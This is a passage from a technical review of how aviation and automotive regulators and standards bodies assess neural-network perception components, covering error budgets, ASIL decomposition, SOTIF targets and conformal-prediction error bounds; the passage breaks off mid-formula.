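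According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking both the amount of data and the model's stability in each. This works for a few variables, but the number of boxes grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with five ranges each give 5¹⁰ boxes, or almost 10 million. One test picture per box would take about 370 times as many pictures as Pai's calculation requires, and one picture gives very little information about the error rate in its box.

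*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correctness over a large input space. This is a good argument for formally verifying properties that must hold for every input. It is weaker for performance targets, because tests can support a claim that a network finds 90 percent of signs, and EASA's definition of learning assurance refers to a specified level of performance.

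Neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system's tables lose some information. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid design, called a Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. The design needs a table of correct answers, and no such table exists for camera images.

Developers must also plan for inputs outside the domain, for example after a sensor fault. EASA expects a monitor to detect these inputs and the rest of the system to keep the aircraft safe. It accepts that detection could be fairly simple for a few numerical inputs but much more complicated for images. Once the system is in service, operators' data feed a continuing safety assessment, so developers can't treat the error rate measured before approval as permanent.

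### Turning the guidance into rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for AI levels 1 and 2. The rules respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

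This proposal sets out a general framework, and a second will apply it to particular parts of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). The detailed limits on severity, the conversion from error rates to failure probabilities and the monitoring described above therefore come from guidance that EASA applies project by project, not from rules in force.

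EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, for comment until 12 August. It adds AI level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge.

This extends the guidance to more techniques and to systems with more authority, but that doesn't mean accepting more severe failures. EASA's announcement doesn't mention any change to the exclusion of levels A and B. An aircraft with nobody on board could in principle use a level 3 system for a task where failure has minor effects. But for most tasks that a pilot now performs in flight, giving the machine more authority also makes its errors more serious, because nobody is there to catch them.

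### United States: one project at a time

The FAA works in the opposite order, from individual projects towards general standards. Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it keeps existing processes wherever they work and seeks new methods only where they clearly don't. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in service. The first approvals will cover only learned systems.

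When existing rules don't settle a question, the FAA and the applicant can agree on an answer in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used an issue paper for a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaced a lengthy calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the project as a deliberately low-risk trial. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is at level D.

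Collins first gave the FAA a white paper describing the network, its intended use and its operational domain. The company also explained where the training data came from and how it selected them, which tools and settings it used for training, and how the trained network performed in tests. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the airworthiness requirements. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

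The case shows that a company can fit evidence about a network into existing certification processes. It is less informative about perception. A wrong altitude recommendation should normally waste fuel without making the flight less safe. If the original calculation is still available, engineers can also use it to check as many of the network's answers as they like, but they have no equivalent calculation for checking a network that interprets camera images.

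The FAA has also told industry which characteristics of a trained model it wants to see evidence about:

| Characteristic | What the applicant has to examine |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | Outputs both inside and outside the operational domain |
| Expected error | The statistical size of the error when the model makes predictions |
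| Level of confidence | How good the calculated output is, as a statistical figure |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

The list sets no acceptable values. Applicants have to define requirements for each system and then show that the deployed version meets them, so they still need something like Pai's fault tree to decide how much error is acceptable.

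### The draft international standard

Both regulators accept DO-178C, so manufacturers don't have to certify the same software in two different ways. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, the cost of duplicate certification could keep machine learning out of aircraft.

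The first issue covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training, and only up to level C. This matches EASA's limit for aircraft, but the August 2025 draft went further for air traffic systems by including SWAL 2, the second-strictest software level, which EASA's concept paper excludes. The committee hasn't agreed on guidance for level A or B.

The committee's draft treats the model and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. Developers set requirements for the unit, manage its data, train and test the model, then pass it to the existing software and hardware processes. They also have to check that the model still performs as intended on the aircraft's computer. The draft places this check at the system or software-architecture level because tests of individual software and hardware items can't show this.

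Publication of the standard has slipped. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. On 2 October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a June 2027 target for supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning. The timing matters to EASA because it wants the standard to support its new rules.

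The FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they install. This objection is persuasive because reviewers can read conventional code and find mistakes that a disciplined process let through, but they can't do that with a network's weights, so someone has to test the network itself.

The committee can reply that the tests are only as reliable as their data, and that evidence about the data comes from the process. If nobody photographed signs in low sun, the installed network could pass every test and still misread signs in that light. The committee's presentation also describes the draft as performance-based, with thresholds for acceptable error. Test results and process evidence depend on each other, but good records of data collection can't compensate for a poor result on the deployed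 model.

Disagreement also remains over what the error rate means. In the committee's presentation, a deployed model counts as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and only the supporting hardware fails randomly. EASA, like Pai, instead wants performance figures to give a cautious estimate of failure probability when the safety assessment requires one.

The two views can lead to the same test but require different work afterwards. Suppose the requirement allows a network to miss signs in up to 12.4 percent of pictures, and it misses them in 10 percent. The network is correct in the committee's sense, but it will still miss some signs. If engineers removed it from the fault tree because it was correct, they would leave those misses out of the error budget.

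### Whether a monitor can lower the network's level

If a verified monitor can stop a network from causing harm, it seems reasonable to develop the monitor to a strict level and the network to a lower one. ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard, covers such designs, but the regulator still has to accept the standard for a particular project.

The system-level standards have long allowed something similar for conventional equipment. Under ARP4754A, the edition before ARP4754B, engineers could assign lower development assurance levels if a failure required errors in two independent parts. For a catastrophic failure, they could develop one part to level A and the other to level C, if errors in the second part alone had no worse than a major effect. They could also develop both parts to level B.

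EASA accepts learned components in aircraft only up to level C. If the same rule applied, a network could be part of a system whose complete failure would be catastrophic, as long as an independent level A monitor could contain the network's errors.

EASA allows developers to use ARP4754B, with adaptation, to assign a level to the learned component as a whole, but it forbids lowering the level of any item inside that component. The component includes the code before and after the network, so a monitor built into the output code can't lower the network's level. EASA's text doesn't expressly forbid a reduction based on a monitor outside the component, and it allows different learned components in one system to have different levels.

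Bezzecchi and colleagues give a stricter account of the policy, in which the learned part must receive the full rigour of its assigned level and developers can't assume it is less critical than the larger system. This leaves open how to assign the level. The committee's presentation is also ambiguous. It rules out using the draft standard if the hazard assessment leads to anything above level C, but doesn't specify whether that level is for the whole function or only for the network after engineers have divided the work.

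The Collins project doesn't settle the question. The FAA did not reduce the requirements on the network because it was only one part of the software, but at level D there was little left to reduce.

EASA accepts the underlying reasoning for tools that organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool must be qualified to a degree that matches the risk. A monitor in flight differs because it has to be right immediately and seldom verifies the network's answer in full. It may also depend on the same camera as the network, in which case the two aren't independent.

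For now, a developer can't count on a lower development assurance level for the network unless the regulator agrees to it for that project. A monitor can still help meet the numerical target, because EASA's method lets engineers include the effect of code that runs after the network when they calculate failure probabilities. A monitor might therefore make a dangerous output a hundred times less likely without reducing the development work on the network.

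### Approvals so far

The Collins issue paper is the most definite decision these sources report, but it approves a method of showing compliance rather than a product. In Europe, several manufacturers have applied under project-specific conditions drawn from the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues still wrote that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. EASA's summary of its recent work for the September conference lists guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved system.

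Many of the systems that developers are now promoting also only give advice. At its September 2026 conference, EASA presented ten finalists chosen from 50 entries. One helps crews compare options during a flight, another analyses safety reports, and another helps engineers with certification paperwork.

What operators record determines whether experience with such systems can justify more demanding ones. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would reach that in a year, so service experience could support a move from systems whose failures have minor effects to systems whose failures have major ones. It couldn't support a move to systems whose failures are catastrophic, because the required rate is far too low to test.

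Even the first step requires someone to notice the errors. A pilot can ignore an altitude recommendation that looks odd. Unless the aircraft records both the recommendation and the better altitude, the flight will count as three more hours of successful operation.

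## What automotive rules permit

Car makers already sell vehicles in which large neural networks interpret camera images and steer, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. In aviation, a network that suggests cruising altitudes is still considered pioneering.

One reason is that a car can slow down when its perception is uncertain. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down and move closer until it gets a better view. If the driving system fails altogether, European Union rules require the car to brake to a standstill in the safest possible place, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

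Regulators also judge automated cars against a different benchmark, human drivers, and the EU suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. Aviation rules allow each catastrophic failure a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The two figures measure different things, because the first counts deaths from the whole driving system and the second covers a single kind of failure that could kill everyone on board. EASA's guidance also keeps learned components out of the two highest assurance levels, but none of the road rules described below has a similar exclusion.

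In many of these cars, a person is also supposed to be watching. At Level 2 on the industry's scale, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver can look away but must take over on request, and at Level 4 the car needs no driver within its operational domain. Tesla's supervised system is at Level 2, and EU countries may vote on its approval on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Supervising a car is harder than supervising the altitude network, because a driver may have only a second to notice that the car hasn't detected a cyclist, while a pilot has time to consider a recommendation.

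Binding laws and voluntary ISO and UL standards both apply to these systems. Manufacturers have good reason to follow even the voluntary standards, because courts and approval authorities can treat them as evidence of good practice.

### Malfunctions: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard on harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one on three scales:

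- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (the situation hardly ever arises) to E4 (it takes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90 percent could).

A table in the standard converts the ratings into an ASIL. If the three numbers add up to 10, the result is ASIL D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, respectively. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management, or QM.

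A malfunction that stops a car from braking for pedestrians in a city rates S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. In a driverless taxi, nobody can step in, so controllability is C3 and the hazard is ASIL D. In a supervised car, controllability could be C1 if nearly every driver would brake in time, and the hazard would then be only ASIL B. To justify the lower grade, the manufacturer needs evidence that drivers still react that well after watching the car drive itself for an hour.

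The standard also sets default targets for random hardware failures. Failures that could cause the hazard must occur less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour at ASIL D and less than 10⁻⁷ at ASIL C. At ASIL B, 10⁻⁷ is a recommendation, and ASIL A has no target. As in aviation, these rates exclude software errors, so a network that misreads one image in a thousand on perfect hardware adds nothing to the hardware failure rate.

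### Sharing an ASIL D requirement

Engineers can split a requirement between two independent elements and develop each to a lower grade, which ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition. Suppose a car must not hit a person in its lane, at ASIL D. A learned detector looks for people in camera images, and a simpler monitor brakes if its radar shows any object within stopping distance. The standard would allow these splits, among others:

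| Learned detector | Radar monitor |
|---|---|
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL A | ASIL C |
| QM | ASIL D |

The last row is attractive for a trained network because ISO 26262's software methods suit one no better than DO-178C's do, but each element still has to meet the requirement by itself. For example, some car radars filter out stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for bridges and manhole covers. A monitor using such a radar couldn't protect a person standing still, so it couldn't take on its share of the requirement.

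The engineers must also show that no single fault can defeat both elements and that a fault in one can't spread to the other. In this example, they would have to check at least the following:

- The detector and monitor don't depend on the same power supply, clock or processor, or a fault in a shared part leaves the car safe.
- The detector can't overwrite the monitor's memory or delay its calculations.
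- The two don't share faulty code or calibration data.
- Heat, vibration or electrical interference can't disable both.

The standard accepts two ASIL B elements as satisfying an ASIL D requirement without multiplying their failure rates. Splitting the requirement this way doesn't relax the hardware target, and the two elements together must still meet the ASIL D value.

This leaves a gap for learned perception. Fog could hide a person from the camera while spray weakened the radar's signal. Neither sensor would have a fault, so an analysis of malfunctions could find the two elements independent even though the same weather made both miss the person.

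### When nothing has broken: ISO 21448

A second voluntary standard, ISO 21448, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), in its guidance on EU law, distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. The specification may be incomplete, for instance because it omits a scenario nobody thought of, or the implementation may have limits, such as sensors that work poorly in some conditions. A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun usually belongs to the second kind.

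Manufacturers set an acceptance criterion, which is the amount of harm they consider tolerable, and derive validation targets from it, which are results they can test for. These are the closest automotive counterpart to an error budget for a network. In outline, the calculation is:

permitted rate of the unsafe behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

P₁ is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it could do harm, P₂ the probability that nobody then prevents an accident, and P₃ the probability that the accident causes the harm in question.

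Suppose a network sometimes sees an obstacle that isn't there and brakes hard on a motorway. The manufacturer decides to tolerate one serious injury from this cause per 100 million hours. Another vehicle is close behind in 10 percent of cases, its driver fails to stop in time in 10 percent of those, and 1 percent of the resulting collisions cause a serious injury. The permitted rate of needless braking is then:

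10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

That rate is one case in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 hours of driving without a case would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, while testing the injury rate directly would take about 300 million hours.

The higher permitted rate depends on the three probabilities, which have to hold for the moments when the network is wrong. If its needless braking happens mostly in dense traffic, and a vehicle is close behind every time, P₁ rises to 1 and the permitted rate falls to once in 100,000 hours. Pai's calculation for runway signs has the same weakness.

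JRC describes three ways of producing the evidence, which manufacturers can combine. One is to simulate many versions of each scenario, including sensor limitations, and weight the results by how often each scenario occurs. Another is to replay recordings of real trips through a new version of the software, though the other drivers in a recording can't react to anything the new version does differently.

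The third way is to test on real roads and divide the acceptance criterion among separate shortcomings. For example, a car might hit a pedestrian only when its camera and radar both miss the person. If the misses are independent, each sensor can miss far more people than the car as a whole may. The same holds for the detectors on Peleska and colleagues' freight trains, and the driving-technology company Mobileye also relies on such redundancy. JRC accepts the division only where the system's architecture supports "a certain degree of statistical independence".

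JRC also warns against simply adding up the remaining risks to judge whether the total is acceptable, because these risks mostly arise in rare and unusual conditions. This warning seems to rule out an ordinary error budget. By the union bound, a sum of correctly measured risks can overstate the total risk but not understate it, so the greater danger is probably the risks that nobody has listed or measured.

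### Standards for the network and the safety case

*ISO/PAS 8800:2024* applies the ideas of both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement within ISO than a full international standard. *UL 4600*, from the US standards organisation UL, covers autonomous products as a whole and requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

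| Topic | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Set requirements for the data, then check for gaps and labelling errors | Argue that the data cover the operational domain |
| Performance targets | Derive them from the vehicle's safety requirements | Choose them and justify the choice |
| Monitoring | Watch for new errors and changed conditions in service | Track indicators tied to claims in the safety case |
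| Residual error | Show that remaining errors don't create unreasonable risk | Argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and revise the case when evidence contradicts it |

Neither document sets an error rate that every network must meet. A manufacturer could comply with both and still choose a poor target, so it matters a lot who reviews the reasoning behind that target.

*UL 4600*'s indicators can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Suppose a safety case claims that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 at a given distance. If vehicles in service miss three in 1,000, the claim is false even if every car stopped in time, and the manufacturer has to correct the system or the argument.

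Two other documents are more general. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, was published in 2025 and offers guidance on Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its table of contents lists recommendations for defining risk acceptance criteria. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, it exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published, so it won't affect most of today's automated cars. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn an earlier technical report on AI and functional safety into requirements for many industries. It was still a draft in 2025, and as a technical specification it would be voluntary even after publication.

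### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations adopted its first rules for fully self-driving cars. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The second also suits countries without this approval step, such as the United States.

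Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the global technical regulation binds every country automatically. According to a United Nations notice (2026), countries can object to Regulation No. 185 or choose not to apply it from the starting date. Countries that accept the global technical regulation still have to decide how to put it into national law.

Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles in service (UN News, 2026). Approval depends on a safety case, which Gardner (2026) describes in *UN automated driving regulation* as a shift away from prescriptive rules. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real-road driving.

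The rules require a level of safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver", but don't quantify it. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The draft did require that the system's driving not cause a collision, but it gave no rate against which to test a network.

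Manufacturers also have some freedom to define the careful driver. A proposed change to the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison and would not presume any single approach better. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority interprets the careful driver fairly strictly, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A manufacturer that used a typical sober driver instead would have an easier target.

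### Numbers in EU law

The EU's binding rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022. They use the vocabulary of ISO 21448, requiring manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. A footnote suggests an acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, lorries, buses and coaches. Manufacturers can use another measure if they show that it leads to no unreasonable risk.

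JRC notes that the figure does not reflect the performance of careful drivers or the best available technology, although the law requires manufacturers to consider both where data exist. The accident records include drunk and distracted drivers, so a limit based on careful drivers alone would presumably be lower.

The law is more exact about particular situations. In towns and on rural roads, for example, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at up to 5 kilometres per hour. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is greater than:

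v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is the 0.1 seconds allowed to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds needed to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, this gives 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Together with the 0.1 seconds, that leaves time for about eight pictures from a camera that takes ten a second. If the software waited for twelve, as the runway sign system does, it would brake almost 0.4 seconds late and hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 30 kilometres per hour. The rule limits how long software can spend confirming what a network detects, but it does not set an error rate for the network.

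An approval authority must accept the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. It audits the manufacturer's safety management, examines the safety argument, and checks parts of it with its own tests. The EU has also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type of driverless vehicle, which limits how many people a mistake could affect.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars are limited to 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. Although a parking car can still kill a child, the Commission, like EASA, is expanding first where a failure would do less harm.

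### Why Britain proposes no number

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. This authorisation is in addition to type approval, for which the government expects to use the UN rules and their safety case. The Act requires safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

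The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) put ten draft principles out for consultation in June. They describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within design limits. Some people had suggested a numerical standard, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against it because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, accident rates vary between types of road, and collision figures are available only after the decision to authorise.

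The EU's figures support the first reason. If 1,500 vehicles each drove for 3,000 hours in a year, a system at the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would have a 64 percent chance of causing no deaths that year. A system twice as dangerous would still have a 41 percent chance.

But this is an argument against using deaths as the test, not against using numbers for more frequent events. The department could ask how often a car fails to notice a pedestrian, which a small fleet can measure. An assessor also can't tell from behavioural principles how many lapses a careful driver is allowed. The government must, however, report each year on how the vehicles perform, so a system will face statistical scrutiny after it is authorised.

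### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against binding federal safety standards and need no approval before sale. Those standards must be specific and objective, which makes it hard to include anything as flexible as a safety case. As of March 2026 there was no federal regulation for automated driving, according to Sidley, so federal law did not set a risk limit for these systems or require a safety case or a comparison with human drivers. States have their own rules, and some require permits.

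The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand the powers of NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and is meant to replace the state rules with a national framework. The United States helped write the UN's global technical regulation, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country won't copy the text into its own law. NHTSA can still investigate vehicles on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

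China also helped to write the global regulation and is building on it with a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026. It includes standardised test scenarios and minimum safety requirements for each level of automation. Neither report mentions a numerical limit on risk.

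| Rules | Latest status | Number for overall risk | Comparison with human drivers | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Adopted, in effect from January 2027 | None | Competent and careful driver | Required |
| EU | In force | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as a suggestion | Data on careful drivers, where available | Safety argument in the approval documents |
| UK | Act passed, principles in draft in June 2026 | None | Careful and competent driver | Expected through type approval |
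| US, federal | No automated-driving regulation as of March 2026 | None | None | None |
| China | Mandatory standard awaiting approval in June 2026 | None reported | Likely to follow the UN rules | Likely to follow the UN rules |

### Who has to be convinced

In aviation, the developer has to convince the regulator before anyone relies on the component, and much of the evidence concerns the component itself, including its training data.

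In Europe, a car manufacturer also has to convince an authority first, but the evidence mainly concerns the whole vehicle and the company that makes it. The authority can ask about the perception network, and a good safety case should cover it. But the law sets no error rate for it, and a manufacturer could argue that radar or cautious driving makes up for a weak camera system. This is reasonable if the argument for independence holds, because a misread picture affects passengers and pedestrians only through what the car does.

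In the United States, the manufacturer mainly judges for itself whether a vehicle is safe enough, and the federal regulator usually acts on evidence from cars already on the road. This lets manufacturers collect service data much sooner, but exposes other road users to the network's errors in the meantime. In Europe, the approval authority accepts the remaining risk when a vehicle type enters service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the driving system's safety throughout its life.

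## Does an error bound for perception hold outside the test data?

A safety proof for a control loop needs a bound on measurement error, but a network that processes camera images has no specification that provides one. Its error depends on the light, the weather, the state of the lens and everything in the scene.

Engineers who want a proof treat the perception network's output as the true value plus a bounded error, and usually set the bound by measuring errors on recorded images. Critics object that this bound describes only the recordings, and that errors may exceed it in new conditions such as fog.

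### True value plus error

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, write the network's output at step k as:

yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ

Here x is the machine's true state, g(x) is the quantity the network should report, and v is the error. If an aircraft is 1.5 metres from the centreline and the network reports 1.9, v is 0.4. The equation holds for any network, however bad, because v is defined as the difference between the network's output and g(x). The substantive claim is therefore the limit on v. With such a limit, engineers can leave the images out of the analysis and treat the error as an ordinary disturbance, as in the taxiway loop.

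*VISION-SLS* (2026) is a method for designing paths and controllers around a limit on perception error. In a benchmark based on a one-tenth-scale racing car, it kept every run safe, compared with 93 percent for an earlier method. Its guarantee holds "given a valid overbound", meaning that the error never exceeds the stated limit. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) criticise control methods that assume a bounded perception error without deriving the bound.

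### Perception contracts

A single limit for all situations is often stricter than the controller needs. A perception contract instead gives a permitted range of outputs for each true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's output lies in the permitted range.
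- Correctness: if the controller acts on any output in that range, the machine stays in its safe set.

In the taxiway loop, the next deviation is 0.6x − 0.5e + d, where x is the current deviation, e is the network's error and d is a disturbance of up to 0.3 metres. A contract that keeps the aircraft within 2 metres of the centreline could permit an error of up to 3.4 metres in either direction when the aircraft is on the centreline. When the aircraft is 2 metres out, the network may understate the deviation by at most 1 metre. The single limit of 1 metre applied this strictest bound at every position.

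Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of motion. Conformance is the disputed limit again, and researchers check it only against data.

Miao and colleagues also use contracts in reverse, while the car is driving. Their software estimates which true states could have produced the network's output, and the controller acts on the riskiest. If the network reports a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could be from 22 to 35, the car behaves as if the gap were 22. They tested this on simulated cruise control in varied weather, using 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and journeys took only 2.8 percent longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the estimated ranges didn't always contain the true state, which is a failure of conformance.

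### How conformal prediction sets a limit

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a limit with a stated probability of holding. Suppose engineers have 999 held-out pictures, know the true distance in each, and accept a 1 percent chance that the limit fails:

1. Run the network on all 999 pictures and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the rank (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990.
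4. Use the 990th smallest error as the limit.

With n cases and an allowance of α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the new picture resembles the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it is no larger than the limit. This argument does not depend on how the network works or whether its errors follow a Gaussian distribution.

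The bound depends on exchangeability, which means that the 1,000 cases, including the new one, were equally likely to arrive in any order. A picture from an unfamiliar airport breaks this assumption if the signs or lighting differ. Consecutive frames from one video also break it, because they resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next flight.

The 1 percent is an average over conditions. Suppose 5 percent of the pictures show haze, and the error exceeds the limit in 20 percent of hazy pictures but never in clear ones. The overall rate is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent, but the rate for an aircraft taxiing on a hazy day is 20 percent. Engineers can calculate a separate limit for haze if they have enough hazy pictures.

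It is also an average over the held-out sets that engineers might have collected. If the cases are independent, a limit calculated from one set of 999 cases will usually have a true failure rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent.

### Small allowances and long runs

With n cases, the smallest allowance that gives a finite limit is 1/(n + 1). For 999 cases that is 0.1 percent, and the limit is then the largest error in the data. For any smaller allowance the rank is 1,000, but there are only 999 errors, so the limit is infinite. No other formula can avoid this without further assumptions, because the new case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the largest error, and we can't tell from the data how much larger it might be. A limit that fails at most once in 10 million uses would need about 10 million cases.

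Long runs use up the allowance quickly. If the limit may fail in 0.01 percent of pictures, then over 1,000 pictures the union bound allows a failure probability of:

1,000 × 0.01% = 10%

At ten pictures a second, that run lasts 100 seconds. Reducing the figure for the run to 1 percent would require an allowance of 0.001 percent per picture, which would take at least 99,999 cases.

Geng and colleagues avoid this sum by treating a whole run as one case and recording its largest error. Errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way, and 99 runs are enough to set a limit with a 1 percent allowance per run.

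### A statistical limit inside a proof

Perception errors often vary with the machine's position. A laser scanner, for example, may work well in a corridor and badly near a corner. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions, give each its own error limit, and split a total allowance of 5 percent among them. With seven equal shares, each region gets about 0.7 percent. If all 1,500 calibration runs visit a region, they take each run's largest error there and set the limit at the 1,491st smallest of these values. They then use reachability analysis to find every state the machine could reach if the errors stay within these limits.

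The tests used two simulated systems. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to drive back and forth to climb a hill, and a neural network estimates its position from an image. In the other, a small racing car takes a corner using a laser scanner. The comparison method sets a separate error bound for each time step instead of each region.

| Result | Limits by region | Limits by time step |
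|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, total width of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car, test runs within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car, computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car, guaranteed distance from the walls | 21.0 cm | 20.0 cm |
| Racing car, test runs within the limits | 97.5% | 94.7% |

Each column shows one of several settings. For Mountain Car, dividing by region gave narrower sets but took five times as long to compute. It made little difference for the racing car. The figures slightly below 95 percent are within the variation expected from calibration and test sets of this size.

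Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate changed conditions, since the network had been trained on sharp ones. But they set the limits using runs with the same blur. The result is good evidence that engineers can get valid limits for a network outside its training conditions if they first collect data there. The experiment doesn't test whether the limits hold if conditions change after engineers set them.

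### Shields and confusion matrices

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a network that chooses among 15 states, each combining one of five taxiway positions with one of three headings. A simulated robot stands in for the aircraft. Conformal prediction gives a set of states that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, rather than an error limit. The shield permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set.

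This can leave the robot with no acceptable action. For example, if the set includes both the far left and the far right of the taxiway, no single action may be acceptable in both positions. Raising the required rate from 95 percent to 99 or 99.5 percent made the sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95 percent, it completed its task more often than with a shield that used only the network's best guess.

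Scarbro and colleagues calculated these results with a probabilistic abstraction, which replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix. They built the table by running the network on test images and counting how often it gave each answer for each true state. A program called a model checker then calculated the probability of failing or getting stuck over as many as 30 steps.

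The abstraction draws a new answer from the table at every step, so, like Pai's formula, it assumes that errors are independent from one picture to the next. If one long shadow causes several misreadings in a row, the calculated probability of failure could be far too low.

The study's formal proof covers a robot with perfect perception. If the shield permits only actions with a risk of at most λ, and the robot starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most:

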